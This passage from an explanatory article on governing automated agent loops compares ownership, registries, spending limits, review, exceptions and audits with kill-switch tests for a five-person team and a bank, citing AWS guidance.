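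People still disagree about how many engineers would bypass a slow process, and nobody has published a measurement. The firm tracks the median wait for registry approval and the number of unregistered loops found in each audit. If both rise together, the process is probably too slow. If approvals are quick but unregistered loops keep appearing, loosening the rules is unlikely to help.

### A five-person team and a bank

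Suppose the firm's policy takes 24 hours of work a month, including audits, exercises and exceptions but not code review. Shared among 40 engineers, that is 36 minutes each. In a five-person team, the same work would take each person almost five hours and cover far fewer loops. The table shows a proposed lighter version for the team and a heavier one for a bank.

| Control | Five-person team | Bank |
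|---|---|---|
| Owner | One engineer, with a deputy | A named executive, supported by a committee |
| Registry | A text file | A central system with an owner in each business unit |
| Spending | One hard limit set with the supplier | Budgets for each unit, which finance checks against bills |
| Review | One person other than the loop's owner | Specialists, with approval before coding and release for the riskiest changes |
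| Exceptions | Rare, because the team can simply change the rule | Written approval from outside the requesting unit |
| Audit | An hour a month, including a test of the kill switch | Auditors who don't report to engineering |

The small team can't separate duties the way the firm does. If it barred both a loop's owner and deputy from approving the loop's changes, only three people could approve them, and fewer during holidays. The team therefore bars only the owner and makes up for the weaker check by giving its loops less access.

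A bank must be able to show a regulator which rules were in force on a given day and who approved each change, so it needs records that the small team would never look at. AWS accepts that companies under strict regulation may keep control central permanently. For other companies, it suggests handing control to a business unit once the unit has, among other things, gone two quarters without a critical incident, appointed a governance lead and tracked the cost of each agent.

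Even a bank doesn't need its heaviest process for every agent. AWS would let staff set up personal assistants themselves, including ones that help with code, provided the assistants can't write to shared systems. By the same logic, the small team should keep a loop report-only if it can't spare anyone to read what the loop changes.
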